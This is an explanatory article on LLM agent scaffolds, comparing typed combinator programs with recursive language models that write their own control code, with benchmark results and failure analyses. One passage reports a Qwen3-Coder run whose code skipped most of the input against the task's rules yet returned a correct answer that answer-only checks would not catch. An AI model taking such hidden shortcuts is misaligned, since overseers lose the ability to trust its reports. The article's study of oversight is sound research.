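# Typed functional combinators in place of model-written control code in LLM agent scaffolds

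## What are agent scaffolds and typed combinators?

An agent scaffold, also called a harness, is the software around a large language model that controls what the model is asked and what happens to its answers. The model only turns text into text, so the scaffold has to read files, search the web, call the model again and end the run. The control flow is the order in which these steps run, including any branches and loops. In many agent systems, the model writes code that sets the control flow, and the scaffold runs it. An alternative borrowed from functional programming puts the control flow in a small program written before the task starts. This program is built from typed combinators, which are ready-made functions with machine-checkable labels for what goes in and what comes out. The model only answers bounded questions inside the program. In a third approach, between these two, the model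 writes the program, but a type checker must accept it before it runs.

### The model, its window and context rot

*The Y-Combinator for LLMs* (Roy, Ji and colleagues, 2026) defines a language model as a function $\mathcal{M}: \Sigma^* \to \Sigma^*$ with a context window $K$. Here $\Sigma^*$ is the set of all strings, so $\mathcal{M}$ takes a string and returns a string. $K$ is the length of the longest input on which the function is defined, or at least reliable, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models process and generate. Nothing carries over from one call to the next, so a chatbot can refer back to the start of a conversation only because the scaffold sends the earlier conversation along with each new message.

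Context windows have grown quickly. GPT-3 could process about 2,048 tokens, according to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), while Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) lists windows of one million tokens for Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 and ten million for Llama 4. But in standard architectures, doubling the input length roughly quadruples the resources the model needs.

Suppose a bus company has 1,000 letters from passengers in a single file and wants to know how many complain about late buses. At 400 tokens a letter, the file is 400,000 tokens long. That is too long for a context window of 128,000 tokens, but it fits in a window of a million.

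Even when the file fits, the model may process it poorly. Context rot is the fall in a model's accuracy as its input gets longer. Chroma measured it on 18 models in the report that popularized the term. In the main test, Chroma hid one sentence (the "needle") in a long text (the "haystack") and gave the models a question that only the hidden sentence answers. It kept the question and the needle fixed and tested eight input lengths and eleven needle positions. Accuracy fell with length in every experiment, and it fell faster when the question and the needle were less similar in meaning. Adding one distractor, a sentence on the same topic that does not answer the question, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. Chroma is a retrieval company, so it has some interest in concluding that people should keep inputs short, but others have found the same decline.

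Its cause is less clear. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) attributes it to length itself, since performance fell even when the models could retrieve everything relevant and all distractions had been removed. The key experiment hid the filler from the model's attention, the mechanism that weighs earlier tokens, but left the evidence as far from the question as before. Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, repeated this masking in a retrieval task and added a control with the same filler left visible. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters and an input of 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell by 46 points with masked filler but did not fall with visible filler. Competing material did lower accuracy, to between 0.11 and 0.21, when statements in the same format as the evidence replaced the filler. Most of that loss came from statements that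 gave a rival answer to the question asked.

Liu's retrieval models were small (at most 3 billion parameters) and the task was artificial. Length may still matter for reasoning. Plain whitespace, which adds no competing content, lowered the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on a multiple-choice knowledge test from 59.1% to 36.0% at 4,096 tokens. The disagreement makes little difference for the bus company, because a file of passengers' letters is both long and full of similar passages.

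Larger models have trouble too. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four flagship models gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers during long searches well before their context windows were full, even on questions of easy or moderate difficulty.

Roy and colleagues put context rot into a formula:

$$\mathcal{A}(n) = \mathcal{A}_0 \cdot \rho^{\,n/K}, \qquad 0 < \rho \le 1.$$

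$\mathcal{A}_0$ is the model's best accuracy, $n$ the length of the input and $\rho$ the decay factor. With $\mathcal{A}_0 = 0.95$ and $\rho = 0.5$, accuracy is about 0.89 when the input fills a tenth of the window and 0.475 when it fills all of it. The formula supports cutting long inputs into short ones, but it is a modelling assumption, and length is its only variable. In Liu's trials on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the logarithm of length explained at most 8% of the variation in loss, while the share of attention that stayed on the evidence explained 35 to 58%.

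### Three ways for a scaffold to act

A developer can write a workflow, a program that fixes the whole procedure in advance. For the letters, the program would split the file into individual letters, send each one to the model with the question "Does this letter complain about a late bus?", and count the yes answers. The model makes up to 1,000 small judgements and has no influence on what happens next. The program handles only the question its developer foresaw, so if the company wants to know which route attracts the angriest letters, someone has to write another program.

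In a tool-using agent that makes one call at a time, the model chooses which steps to take and in what order, but each step comes from the developer's list of tools. The scaffold gives the model this list, which might include a tool that searches the file for a word and one that fetches a letter by number. The model requests one tool, and the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, until the model replies with an answer instead of a request. A full count across 1,000 letters takes a great many turns. Unless the scaffold trims the conversation, every letter the model has fetched stays in it, so the model ends up with the long input that the company wanted to avoid.

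Or the model can write code. A REPL (read-eval-print loop) is an interactive session, like the Python prompt, that reads a piece of code, runs it, prints the output and keeps the variables for the next piece. If the scaffold stores the file in a variable, the model can write a short loop that passes each letter to a separate model call and adds up the results. The 400,000 tokens never enter the window of the model that wrote the loop. In outline, Roy and colleagues describe the cycle like this:

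```
repeat:
    code          <- model(history)
    state, output <- run(state, code)
    add the output to history
    stop if state contains a final answer
```

Recursive language models are scaffolds that apply this cycle to the prompt itself. The cycle is flexible because the model can write code for questions that no developer anticipated. But it has no upper limit on the number of rounds, and nothing checks the code before it runs. A scaffold made of typed combinators goes back to a program fixed in advance, but one built from parts general enough for many tasks.

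### Types, pure functions and four combinators

A type is a category of values. `Text` is the type of strings, `Nat` the type of natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), `Bool` the type with the two values true and false, and `List Text` the type of lists of strings. Functions also have types. A function that counts the words in a string has the type `Text → Nat` because it takes text and returns a natural number. A type checker verifies, without running the program, that every function receives arguments of the right type.

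A function's type doesn't specify whether the function does anything besides return a result. A pure function only returns a result, which depends only on its arguments. Counting words is pure, but deleting a file or reading the clock is not. A call to a language model usually isn't pure either, because models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Roy and colleagues still write the model as an ordinary function, and treat it as the only source of uncertainty in an otherwise deterministic library.

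Four members of that library are enough for the letters:

| Combinator | Type | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | `Text × Nat → List Text` | cuts a string into a given number of consecutive chunks |
| FILTER | `(α → Bool) × List α → List α` | keeps the items that pass a test |
| MAP | `(α → β) × List α → List β` | applies a function to every item |
| REDUCE | `(β × β → β) × List β → β` | merges all items into one, two at a time |

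The Greek letters stand for any type, so the same MAP works on strings, numbers or lists. FILTER, MAP and REDUCE each take another function as an argument, so they can build larger computations from smaller ones. SPLIT would often cut through the middle of a letter because letters differ in length, so the example uses a variant, `splitLetters : Text → List Text`, that cuts at the line between letters.

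Two more functions complete the program. `mentionsBus : Text → Bool` checks for the word "bus". `judge : Text → Nat` prepends the question to a letter, calls the model, and turns "yes" into 1 and "no" into 0.

```
file                                         : Text
letters  = splitLetters(file)                : List Text
relevant = FILTER(mentionsBus, letters)      : List Text
verdicts = MAP(judge, relevant)              : List Nat
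total    = REDUCE(+, verdicts)               : Nat
```

Suppose a file contains four letters: A is a complaint about a late bus, B is praise for a bus driver, C is a question about a lost umbrella, and D is a complaint that the bus never came. `splitLetters` produces [A, B, C, D], and FILTER leaves [A, B, D]. MAP calls the model once for each of these three letters and, if the model judges correctly, produces [1, 0, 1]. REDUCE adds these up to 2. The number of model calls equals the length of the filtered list, so the scaffold can estimate the bill before the first call. Each verdict depends on only one letter, so the calls can run in any order or all at once.

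Suppose the programmer forgets to turn the model's answers into numbers and writes `MAP(model, relevant)`. The result has type `List Text`, but addition needs numbers, so the type checker rejects the program before any letters are sent to the model. An unchecked Python script with the same mistake would make every paid model call and then crash at the sum.

Types also help reveal awkward cases. The type of `judge` requires a number for every text, so if the model answers "partly", a careless implementation would count anything except "yes" as 0 and leave the letter out of the total without reporting a problem. The chapter *More on the Simply Typed Lambda-Calculus* in the online textbook *Software Foundations* handles division by zero with the type `Nat + Unit`, meaning either a number or a bare marker of failure. If `judge` had that result type, `REDUCE(+, verdicts)` would no longer pass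 the type checker, and the programmer would have to decide how to handle unclear answers. The type of REDUCE doesn't account for empty lists. If no letter mentions a bus, the list is empty and REDUCE has no item to return. The usual fix is to supply a starting value, here 0.

Other mistakes pass the checker. A letter that says "the number 42 never turned up" does not contain the word "bus", so FILTER drops it. The model may also misread sarcasm. In both cases the program has correct types and finishes on time but returns a wrong number.

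### Lambda calculus

Functions that take other functions as arguments have a theory of their own, the lambda calculus, which the logician Alonzo Church developed in the 1930s. Its expressions come in three forms:

- a variable, such as $x$
- an abstraction $\lambda x.\,e$, which is the function that takes $x$ and returns $e$
- an application $e_1\, e_2$, which applies the function $e_1$ to the argument $e_2$

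Computation consists of one rule, substitution, whose technical name is β-reduction. To apply $\lambda x.\,e$ to an argument $a$, write $a$ in place of $x$ throughout $e$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lambda Calculus* (2012) illustrates this with a polynomial:

$$(\lambda x.\; x^2 - 2x + 5)\;2 \;\to\; 2^2 - 2\cdot 2 + 5 = 5.$$

(The bare calculus has no numbers. They can be encoded as functions, but examples that take arithmetic for granted are easier to read.) Functions with two arguments need no extra rule, because a function can return another function. For example, applying $\lambda x.\,\lambda y.\,x$ to $a$ gives $\lambda y.\,a$, which returns $a$ for any argument. If an argument contains a variable that the function also uses internally, the internal one must be renamed before the function is applied.

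In this theory, a combinator is an expression with no free variables, which means that every variable in it gets its value from a surrounding $\lambda$. Software libraries use the word more loosely. For example, $\lambda x.\,x$ is a combinator in the strict sense, but $\lambda x.\,x\,y$ is not, because its result depends on the value of $y$.

An expression may also apply a variable to itself, as in $x\,x$, which is enough to produce a computation that never ends. When $\lambda x.\,x\,x$ is applied to a copy of itself, substituting the copy for $x$ gives the copy applied to itself. This is the original expression, so the same step repeats forever.

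### Recursion through a fixed point

A recursive function calls itself on a smaller problem. For example, the factorial of 0 is 1, and the factorial of any larger $n$ is $n$ times the factorial of $n-1$. A Python function can call itself by name, but functions in the lambda calculus have no names, so they need another way to refer to themselves.

The solution starts with a recipe for a single step, which receives the solver for smaller problems as an argument:

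$$G = \lambda f.\,\lambda n.\;\begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } n = 0 \\ n \cdot f(n-1) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

$G$ never calls itself. For any function $f$, $G(f)$ is correct at 0. Applying $G$ to that result gives a function that is correct at 0 and 1. Each further application extends the correct range by one, so four applications are enough for the factorial of 3. The factorial function is already correct everywhere, so applying $G$ to it returns a function that behaves the same. A value that a function leaves unchanged is called a fixed point, and Tatlock (2015) notes in the lecture slides *E15 Recursion* that a recipe of this kind has exactly one, the factorial.

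The fixed point operator, fix, produces it. Its defining property is $\text{fix}\,G = G\,(\text{fix}\,G)$, which permits one more unfolding of the recipe whenever the computation needs it. For the factorial of 3:

```
(fix G) 3
= if 3 = 0 then 1 else 3 · (fix G)(2)
= 3 · (fix G)(2)
= 3 · (2 · (fix G)(1))
= 3 · (2 · (1 · (fix G)(0)))
= 3 · (2 · (1 · 1))
= 6
```

At 0 the recipe takes the branch without $f$, so the unfolding stops there.

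In the lambda calculus it is possible to build such an operator from nothing but variables, abstraction and application. The best-known one is the Y combinator, due to the logician Haskell Curry:

$$Y = \lambda f.\,(\lambda x.\,f\,(x\,x))\,(\lambda x.\,f\,(x\,x)).$$

Applied to $G$, it unfolds as follows:

$$Y\,G \;\to\; (\lambda x.\,G\,(x\,x))\,(\lambda x.\,G\,(x\,x)) \;\to\; G\,\big((\lambda x.\,G\,(x\,x))\,(\lambda x.\,G\,(x\,x))\big).$$

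The middle expression reappears inside the last one with a $G$ in front, and self-application lets it reproduce itself this way as often as necessary. In their short primer on the lambda calculus, Roy and colleagues write that $Y\,G$ reduces to $G\,(Y\,G)$. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, strictly, the two expressions only reduce to a common third one, but they are still equal, which is enough for recursion. In practice, the order of evaluation matters more. Python evaluates an argument before passing it to a function, so a literal copy of $Y$ in Python unfolds until the memory for nested calls runs out. Programmers in such languages use a variant that delays the unfolding, or simply give the function a name.

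### Why typed languages add fix

In the simply typed lambda calculus, every variable has a type, and a function of type $A \to B$ can be applied only to an argument of type $A$. The Y combinator breaks this rule because it contains $x\,x$, which applies $x$ to itself. Here $x$ needs type $A \to B$ as the function and type $A$ as the argument, so $A$ and $A \to B$ would have to be the same type. No finite type satisfies this, because $A \to B$ contains $A$ and is therefore always longer.

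No other combinator can avoid this problem. Software Foundations' *Normalization of STLC* proves that every well-typed program in this calculus halts. If a well-typed expression acted as a fixed point operator, applying it to the function that adds 1 would produce a number equal to itself plus one. No such number exists, so the computation would never halt, which contradicts the theorem.

Every program in the simply typed calculus halts, but without recursion or some substitute for it the calculus is too weak for general programming, so typed languages add recursion as an extra construct. The textbook version is $\text{fix}$, which has one typing rule: if $e$ has type $T \to T$, then $\text{fix}\,e$ has type $T$. For the factorial, the recipe $G$ turns one function from numbers to numbers into another, so $T$ is `Nat → Nat` and $\text{fix}\,G$ is a function of that type.

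Adding $\text{fix}$ removes the guarantee that every well-typed program terminates. The identity function $\lambda x.\,x$ has type $T \to T$ for every $T$, so $\text{fix}\,(\lambda x.\,x)$ has type $T$, but it reduces to itself forever. The same rule gives the fixed point of "add 1" the type `Nat`, although evaluating it never produces a number. In a language with $\text{fix}$, a function of type `Text → Nat` may therefore never return, but if it does, the result is a number.

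Proof that a recursive program stops then has to come from a separate argument, normally that something shrinks with every call. For the factorial, $n$ drops by one each time until it reaches 0. If the language allows negative numbers, the recipe above runs forever on −1 because the count never hits 0, while Tatlock's version tests for $n < 1$ and stops at once. The proof assistant Coq makes shrinking a rule of the language and rejects recursive definitions that break it. λ-RLM, the system of Roy and colleagues, uses fix to cut a long document into pieces, and the pieces again, until each is short enough for the model. There the length of the text has to shrink. A SPLIT that returned the whole document as one of its pieces would still have the correct type, but the recursion would never end.

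## What happens when the model writes its own control code?

*Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2026) introduced the recursive language model (RLM), in which the model writes its own control code, including the recursion, while the task runs. This code is unchecked, and because the recursion isn't written until the run, nobody can prove beforehand that the pieces will get smaller with each call.

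### The loop

The scaffold stores the prompt $P$ in a REPL variable and adds a function that calls a model. Then it starts the usual cycle of writing and running code, but shows the model only short descriptions of the prompt and the output:

```
state   <- REPL session with P in a variable and a model-calling function
history <- [short description of state]
repeat:
    code          <- model(history)
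    state, output <- run(state, code)
    history       <- history + code + short description of output
    if Final has a value in state: return that value
```

The root model, which writes the code, starts with only the prompt's length, a short excerpt from its beginning and instructions for reading more. For the bus company's file, it would learn that the variable holds about 1.6 million characters and starts with, say, "Dear Sir or Madam".

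The root model might then print the first 2,000 characters to find out how the file separates one letter from the next. The REPL runs this code, and the scaffold adds the code and a shortened copy of the output to the history. If the code prints the entire file, the model sees just the start of it, so it has to keep long results in variables. A round or two later it may write:

```
verdicts = []
for letter in letters:
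    verdicts.append(llm_query("Late bus? Answer yes or no. " + letter))
Final = verdicts.count("yes")
```

Here the scaffold supplies the function `llm_query`, and the run ends once `Final` has a value. In the software that Zhang and colleagues tested, the model instead ends the run by wrapping an answer in `FINAL(...)` or a variable name in `FINAL_VAR(...)`. This convention caused several of the failures described below.

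Shortening the output also limits the number of rounds. If each round adds at most $c$ tokens to the history, a root model with a window of $K$ tokens has room for about $K/c$ rounds. With GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens and 2,000 tokens a round, that is about 136 rounds. But a single round can start any number of model calls, so this does not limit the total amount of work.

The recursion depth is the number of levels of model calls below the root. At depth 0, the root model has the REPL but cannot call other models. At depth 1, its code can make plain calls, which a model answers directly. At depth 2, its code can also start a second RLM with its own REPL, and that RLM's code can make plain calls. The developer sets the maximum depth, and any request for an RLM beyond it becomes a plain call.

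### Calls inside loops

Many agents can delegate work to other model calls, but the model has to write out each request individually, so it delegates a few tasks at most. In an RLM, the model can start 1,000 calls with three lines of code. Zhang and colleagues write that the work an RLM does on a prompt of length $|P|$ can grow at least in proportion to the length, $\Omega(|P|)$, or even to its square, $\Omega(|P|^2)$.

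Counting complaints about late buses takes one judgement per letter, so the work grows with the length of the file. Finding all pairs of letters about the same incident could take one judgement per pair, and 1,000 letters form 499,500 pairs, which the model's code can go through with two nested loops. The list of matching pairs may be too long for the model to write in one reply, but the code can build it in a variable, and the scaffold returns the whole list.

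Often only part of this work needs a language model. In one run in the paper, the root model, Qwen3-Coder, was given 787 trivia questions by different users and had to list all pairs of users who had both asked certain kinds of question. It classified the questions through model calls in batches of 100. Ordinary Python then picked out 131 users and formed all their pairs in two milliseconds.

### Benchmarks and scores

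Zhang and colleagues chose benchmarks that differ in how much of the input matters:

- S-NIAH (single needle in a haystack) has 50 needle tests like Chroma's, each with one phrase or number to find. The amount to find stays the same however long the text gets.
- BrowseComp-Plus supplies 1,000 documents, 6 to 11 million tokens in total, and asks questions that require evidence from several of them. The experiment used 150 questions.
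- CodeQA, a part of the LongBench-v2 benchmark, has multiple-choice questions about code repositories of 23,000 to 4.2 million tokens.
- OOLONG has 50 tasks on lists of trivia questions, each about 131,000 tokens long. Every question belongs to one of six categories, such as "location" or "numeric value", but the list doesn't include the labels. A typical task asks which of two categories is more common, so almost every line matters. A numerical answer $\hat{y}$ scores $0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$, where $y$ is the right number, so an answer that is off by one earns 0.75 and one that is off by five earns 0.24.
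- OOLONG-Pairs has 20 tasks on 32,000 tokens of the same kind of data. Each asks for all pairs of users who meet a condition. The F1 score rewards listing many of the right pairs and few wrong ones.

The main experiments used two models from 2025, GPT-5 and the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-480B. GPT-5 wrote the code and the cheaper GPT-5-mini answered the calls. The baselines included a direct call with the whole prompt, a summary agent that compresses its history whenever the context window fills, and CodeAct, an agent that writes code but keeps the prompt in its context window.

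| Model and scaffold | CodeQA | BrowseComp-Plus | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, summary agent | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5, RLM depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.5 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, direct | 20.0 | 0.0 | 36.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, summary agent | 50.0 | 38.0 | 44.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM depth 0 | 66.0 | 46.0 | 43.5 | 17.3 |
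| Qwen3-Coder, RLM depth 1 | 56.0 | 44.7 | 48.0 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM depth 2 | 54.0 | 68.0 | 26.0 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder, RLM depth 3 | 44.0 | 68.7 | 32.0 | 21.1 |

The zeros for BrowseComp-Plus are unsurprising, since the documents don't fit in either model's window. OOLONG-Pairs is more informative because its 32,000 tokens fit easily, yet GPT-5 scored 0.1 on its own, compared with 58.0 at depth 1 and 76.0 at depth 3. CodeAct with the ability to call other models reached 28.4, so access to code and sub-calls explains only part of the gain.

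The revised paper also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.1. Moving the prompt out of the context window raised its score from 0.0 to 84.0 on BrowseComp-Plus but only from 0.1 to 6.5 on OOLONG-Pairs. Storing the prompt outside the window may therefore be most of what a scaffold needs to search a large collection.

Another experiment tested long reasoning instead of long input, using LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent parts. GPT-5.2 solved 38.7% directly and 50.6% as an RLM, but the RLM did much worse in mathematics (5.6% against 26.0%) and computer science (11.0% against 40.4%). Zhang and colleagues then added a detailed procedure to the prompt: list the sub-problems and their dependencies, solve them in order through model calls, and check each answer before using it. The RLM's total score rose to 65.6%, and it beat the direct model in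 every subject. The model still wrote the code, but the researchers had prescribed most of its control flow. The gain also depended on the REPL, since similar hints lowered the direct model's score to 28.6%.

### Costs with a long tail

An RLM can be very cheap to run. On one BrowseComp-Plus question, a run over 1,000 documents totaling 8.3 million tokens cost 8 cents. The question was who had won a beauty pageant at a town festival named after a stew. GPT-5 generated some likely names and used ordinary code to search the documents for them. It then sent one promising document to a model call and confirmed the answer with two more calls.

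Other runs cost far more. On OOLONG, GPT-5 on its own averaged $0.14 per task in the January version of the paper, with a standard deviation of $0.02. The RLM averaged $0.43 with a standard deviation of $0.85, about twice the mean, which points to a few very expensive runs. Qwen3-Coder at depth 2 averaged $1.88 on CodeQA, with a standard deviation of $3.30. According to Zhang and colleagues, the median RLM run with GPT-5 cost less than the median direct call, but outliers made the RLM more expensive on average.

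Running times vary just as widely, partly because the software made model calls one at a time. Parallel calls would shorten the slow runs but wouldn't lower their cost.

### How much do the sub-calls help?

A group at Apple reran the RLM with and without sub-calls. Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, used the same two models and three of the same benchmarks. The GPT-5 scores differ from those in the January version of the original paper:

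| GPT-5 as an RLM | Original, no sub-calls | Original, sub-calls | Rerun, no sub-calls | Rerun, sub-calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 58.0 | 62.0 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 88.0 | 91.3 | 89.7 | 86.0 |
| OOLONG | 36.0 | 56.5 | 50.5 | 53.0 |

In the original, sub-calls helped on all three benchmarks and added 20 points on OOLONG. In the rerun, they added only 2.5 points on OOLONG and lowered the other two scores. Some of this is chance, since each of the 50 OOLONG tasks is worth two points, but a gain that shrinks this much is not a firm result. With Qwen3-Coder, sub-calls did help on all three benchmarks in the rerun, but most of the improvement on CodeQA came from storing the prompt in the REPL, which raised the score from 20.0 to 53.8. Adding sub-calls raised it to 59.8. The rerun did not include OOLONG-Pairs, where the original advantage of sub-calls is clearest.

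The two papers also disagree about short inputs. Zhang and colleagues found that the RLM with GPT-5 consistently beat direct calls once inputs exceeded about 16,000 tokens, but Alizadeh and colleagues found that RLMs often did worse than direct calls below 131,000 tokens. The choice of tasks may explain part of the disagreement, because Alizadeh and colleagues tested on all of LongBench-v2, including questions about dialogues and documents, where RLMs helped less than on code and structured data.

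The paper's own method, SRLM, has the model attempt each task eight times in parallel. It takes the most common answer, then uses the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning to choose among the programs that produced that answer. With Qwen3-Coder on BrowseComp-Plus, this raised the score from 37.1 to 59.7. The comparison holds running time equal, but eight attempts use far more tokens than one. The size of the gain suggests that the result of a single RLM run depends heavily on which program the model happens to write.

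### Failures in the original runs

Some of the worst failures Zhang and colleagues describe in their own work involve too many model calls. Without a warning in its prompt, Qwen3-Coder used a separate call for everything, which led to thousands of calls on basic tasks. They addressed this by adding a paragraph that asked it to put about 200,000 characters into each call.

Model-written control code didn't always work. On one OOLONG task with 3,182 trivia questions, Qwen3-Coder wrote a function that made one call per line, and one step of the run made 382 calls. GPT-5 typically makes about ten calls for such a task. One code block in the run also stopped after the first 1,000 questions, although the task forbade estimates. The final answer was correct, so checking only the answer would not reveal the shortcut.

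A model can also lose a correct answer. In the run with the pairs of users, which cost $1.12, Qwen3-Coder had a finished list in a variable after the first round. It tried to return the list with `FINAL_VAR`, but the scaffold didn't accept it. The model checked the list twice, then rebuilt it from scratch five times with new model calls. When the scaffold finally required an answer, the model wrote a different, incorrect list instead of returning the stored one.

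The ending convention also led some models to submit their plan as the final answer. When Zhang and colleagues collected Qwen3-Coder runs as training data for a smaller model, they found that 16% of turns misused `FINAL` and 13% misused `FINAL_VAR`. They had to repair these turns with a script before training.

Weak coders do badly as root models. Qwen3-8B scored 2.0 on BrowseComp-Plus as an RLM and 14.0 after training on those repaired runs. In *Recursive Language Models on Commodity Hardware*, Patel (2026) saw a similar problem in a needle test with a 2-billion-parameter model on a laptop. At 16,000 tokens, the RLM found 67% of the needles and the direct model found all of them. Patel blames faulty code for the gap, but the test used only three needle positions per length, so the difference may be a single needle.

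Reasoning models have a different problem. In several runs, Qwen3-235B-A22B, which thinks at length before it answers, hit the output token limit before finishing.

Open-ended code lets a model correct itself. Zhang and colleagues report that RLMs frequently recovered from a bad first plan, although the first plan still strongly influenced the final score. Example runs in the prompt improved both, even when they were unrelated to the task.

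Developers can limit the code's model use without checking the code itself. A change to the official software, *feat* by rawwerks, claude and alexzhang13, added a dollar spending limit that also covers any RLMs the first one starts. In DSPy's *RLM*, a version of the scaffold in a programming library for language models, one counter covers all model calls in a run, and a batch of three prompts counts as three. Such limits cap the bill, but a run that reaches one may end without an answer. The code can also do damage without making any model calls. By default, the official software runs it on the user's machine, and the documentation warns that this is risky if malicious users can influence the prompt.

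### Does deeper recursion help?

*Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) tested the official RLM software with two other open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. It compared direct model calls to RLM runs at depths 1 and 2, using 20 tasks each from S-NIAH and OOLONG. The OOLONG inputs ranged from about 1,000 to 65,000 tokens.

| Model and scaffold | S-NIAH | OOLONG |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.2, direct | 100.0 | 0.0 |
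| DeepSeek v3.2, RLM depth 1 | 85.0 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2, RLM depth 2 | 70.0 | 33.7 |
| Kimi K2, direct | 100.0 | 86.6 |
| Kimi K2, RLM depth 1 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2, RLM depth 2 | 90.0 | 55.0 |

Depth 2 did worse than depth 1 in three of the four comparisons and equally well in the fourth. DeepSeek's average time on S-NIAH rose from 3.6 seconds for a direct call to 89.3 at depth 1 and 344.5 at depth 2.

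The logs contain some odd failures. When asked for the "magic numbers" hidden in a text, DeepSeek at depth 2 ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics (2, 8, 20, 28 and so on). Kimi K2 spent 20 minutes on one OOLONG task and then returned a line of Python that would have printed the answer. On another OOLONG task, DeepSeek took over 12 minutes and returned a long step-by-step derivation instead of the short answer requested.

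DeepSeek's jump from 0.0 to 42.1 on OOLONG, the most striking gain in the table, is misleading. Wang explains in a debugging note that the direct model had found the answers, but the scoring program rejected them because they were wrapped in long explanations. The jump may therefore reflect better formatting more than better reasoning. The losses from depth 1 to depth 2 are small in absolute terms. DeepSeek lost three tasks out of 20 on S-NIAH and less than two tasks' worth of points on OOLONG, all in a single run. The increase in running time, however, is too large to dismiss.

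These results agree with part of the original paper. Qwen3-Coder's score on OOLONG also fell, from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. Zhang and colleagues attribute such losses to syntax errors. Qwen3-Coder makes many of them, and at greater depth each sub-call must also write working code. GPT-5 makes far fewer, which fits its improvement from 58.0 to 76.0 on OOLONG-Pairs. The failures in Wang's logs mostly concern formatting and stopping, but they would multiply with depth in the same way.

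Input length may also matter. Qwen3-Coder gained from depth 2 on BrowseComp-Plus, where the documents run to millions of tokens and a sub-problem can itself be too large for one call. Wang's inputs were short enough to read whole in one call, so a second level could add little. But length can't be the full explanation, because GPT-5 gained on OOLONG-Pairs with inputs of 32,000 tokens. The prompts may also have differed. At depths above 1, Zhang and colleagues told the model when a plain call is enough and when to start another RLM, and Wang reports no such instruction. Separating these explanations would require running GPT-5 and the open-weight models on the same inputs, with the same prompts, at every depth.

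## Why take control flow away from the model?

An RLM can fail in two ways. The model can misjudge a letter, or it can write code that skips letters, makes too many calls or returns the wrong variable. Roy and colleagues built λ-RLM to get rid of the coding errors and leave the model only the judgements. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. When a model writes its own control code, that code adds a second source of error to the model's judgement of content.
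2. Many long-context tasks need a model only on small pieces of the input. Ordinary code can do the splitting, filtering and merging.
3. If a program exists before the run, people can inspect it and work out limits on its running time and cost.
4. So for these tasks, the model should answer bounded questions inside such a program.

### How well the premises hold

The runaway calls and lost answers in Zhang and colleagues' runs leave little doubt that model-written control code goes wrong. But a fixed program can also be wrong, because its developer may have designed it for a different kind of task. Suppose the model's judgements are good enough with probability $a$, its control code is suitable with probability $c$, and the fixed program suits the task with probability $s$. If these are independent, the RLM succeeds with probability $ac$ and the fixed scaffold with probability $as$. With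 $a = 0.9$, $c = 0.7$ and $s = 0.95$, that is 63% against about 86%. If the model writes better control code, with $c = 0.98$, the RLM succeeds 88% of the time and beats the fixed scaffold. The fixed scaffold's advantage should therefore shrink as models get better at coding. The calculation also slightly favours the fixed scaffold, since a model that controls its own steps can recheck a suspicious answer and so raise $a$.

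λ-RLM doesn't take every control decision away from the model, either. The model still picks the task type from a short menu, on the basis of the document's length and first 500 characters. A wrong choice sends the whole document through the wrong program.

Whether the model can work on small pieces separately depends on the task. A program can find pairs of letters about the same incident by asking the model for the route, date and stop in each letter, then comparing all the pairs in ordinary code. That takes 1,000 model calls. But if one passenger complains about "the singing driver" and another about "an awful rendition of Yesterday", and neither gives a date, someone has to read the two letters together to see the connection. Roy and colleagues provide plans for six types of task, including search, classification and pairwise comparison, and don't claim that their library is exhaustive.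 Tasks that change direction as the evidence comes in are the hardest to fit into it.

People can inspect a program before the run and put limits on it only if it is short and every loop in it has a bound. A 5,000-line script also exists before the run, but its own developer may be unable to predict what it will do. Types help with the narrower problem of whether the parts fit together.

### Reliability, predictable cost and oversight

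There are three different reasons to want a fixed program, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A reliable scaffold regularly produces right answers. Testing reliability requires running the same models on the same tasks under both kinds of control, with many runs per input because RLM results vary from run to run. Some tasks should be ones the library's designers did not foresee, since otherwise the choice of tasks makes $s$ close to 1 from the start.

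To check that cost is predictable, the developer has to forecast the bill before the run and compare it with the actual bill, especially in the worst cases. This comparison doesn't measure accuracy. A program that sends only the first page of each document to the model has a very predictable cost but is often wrong.

Oversight means that a person or an automated monitor can find out what the system is doing and catch its mistakes. Correct answers are weak evidence of oversight, because a run can take a forbidden shortcut and still get the answer right, as one of Zhang and colleagues' runs did. To test oversight directly, researchers could plant errors in runs of both kinds of scaffold, give the records to reviewers, and count how many errors the reviewers caught, how long they took and how often they raised a false alarm.

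An RLM's scaffold can save all the code and its output for reviewers to inspect, but the code changes from one run to the next. If the bus company processes a new file every day for a year, it will have 365 programs to review with an RLM, but only one with a fixed scaffold, and it can review that one before the first letter arrives.

Roy and colleagues argue for their design mostly on grounds of reliability and compute use. They say it guarantees termination, makes computation predictable and leaves fewer critical decisions to the model. They also call the controller "auditable", which is a claim about oversight.

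### Does the case need lambda calculus?

Roy and colleagues compare lambda calculus with two alternatives. One is the finite state machine, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them according to its input. It remembers only its current state, so it can track nesting only up to a fixed depth. Roy and colleagues reject it because decomposing a document can require arbitrarily deep recursion.

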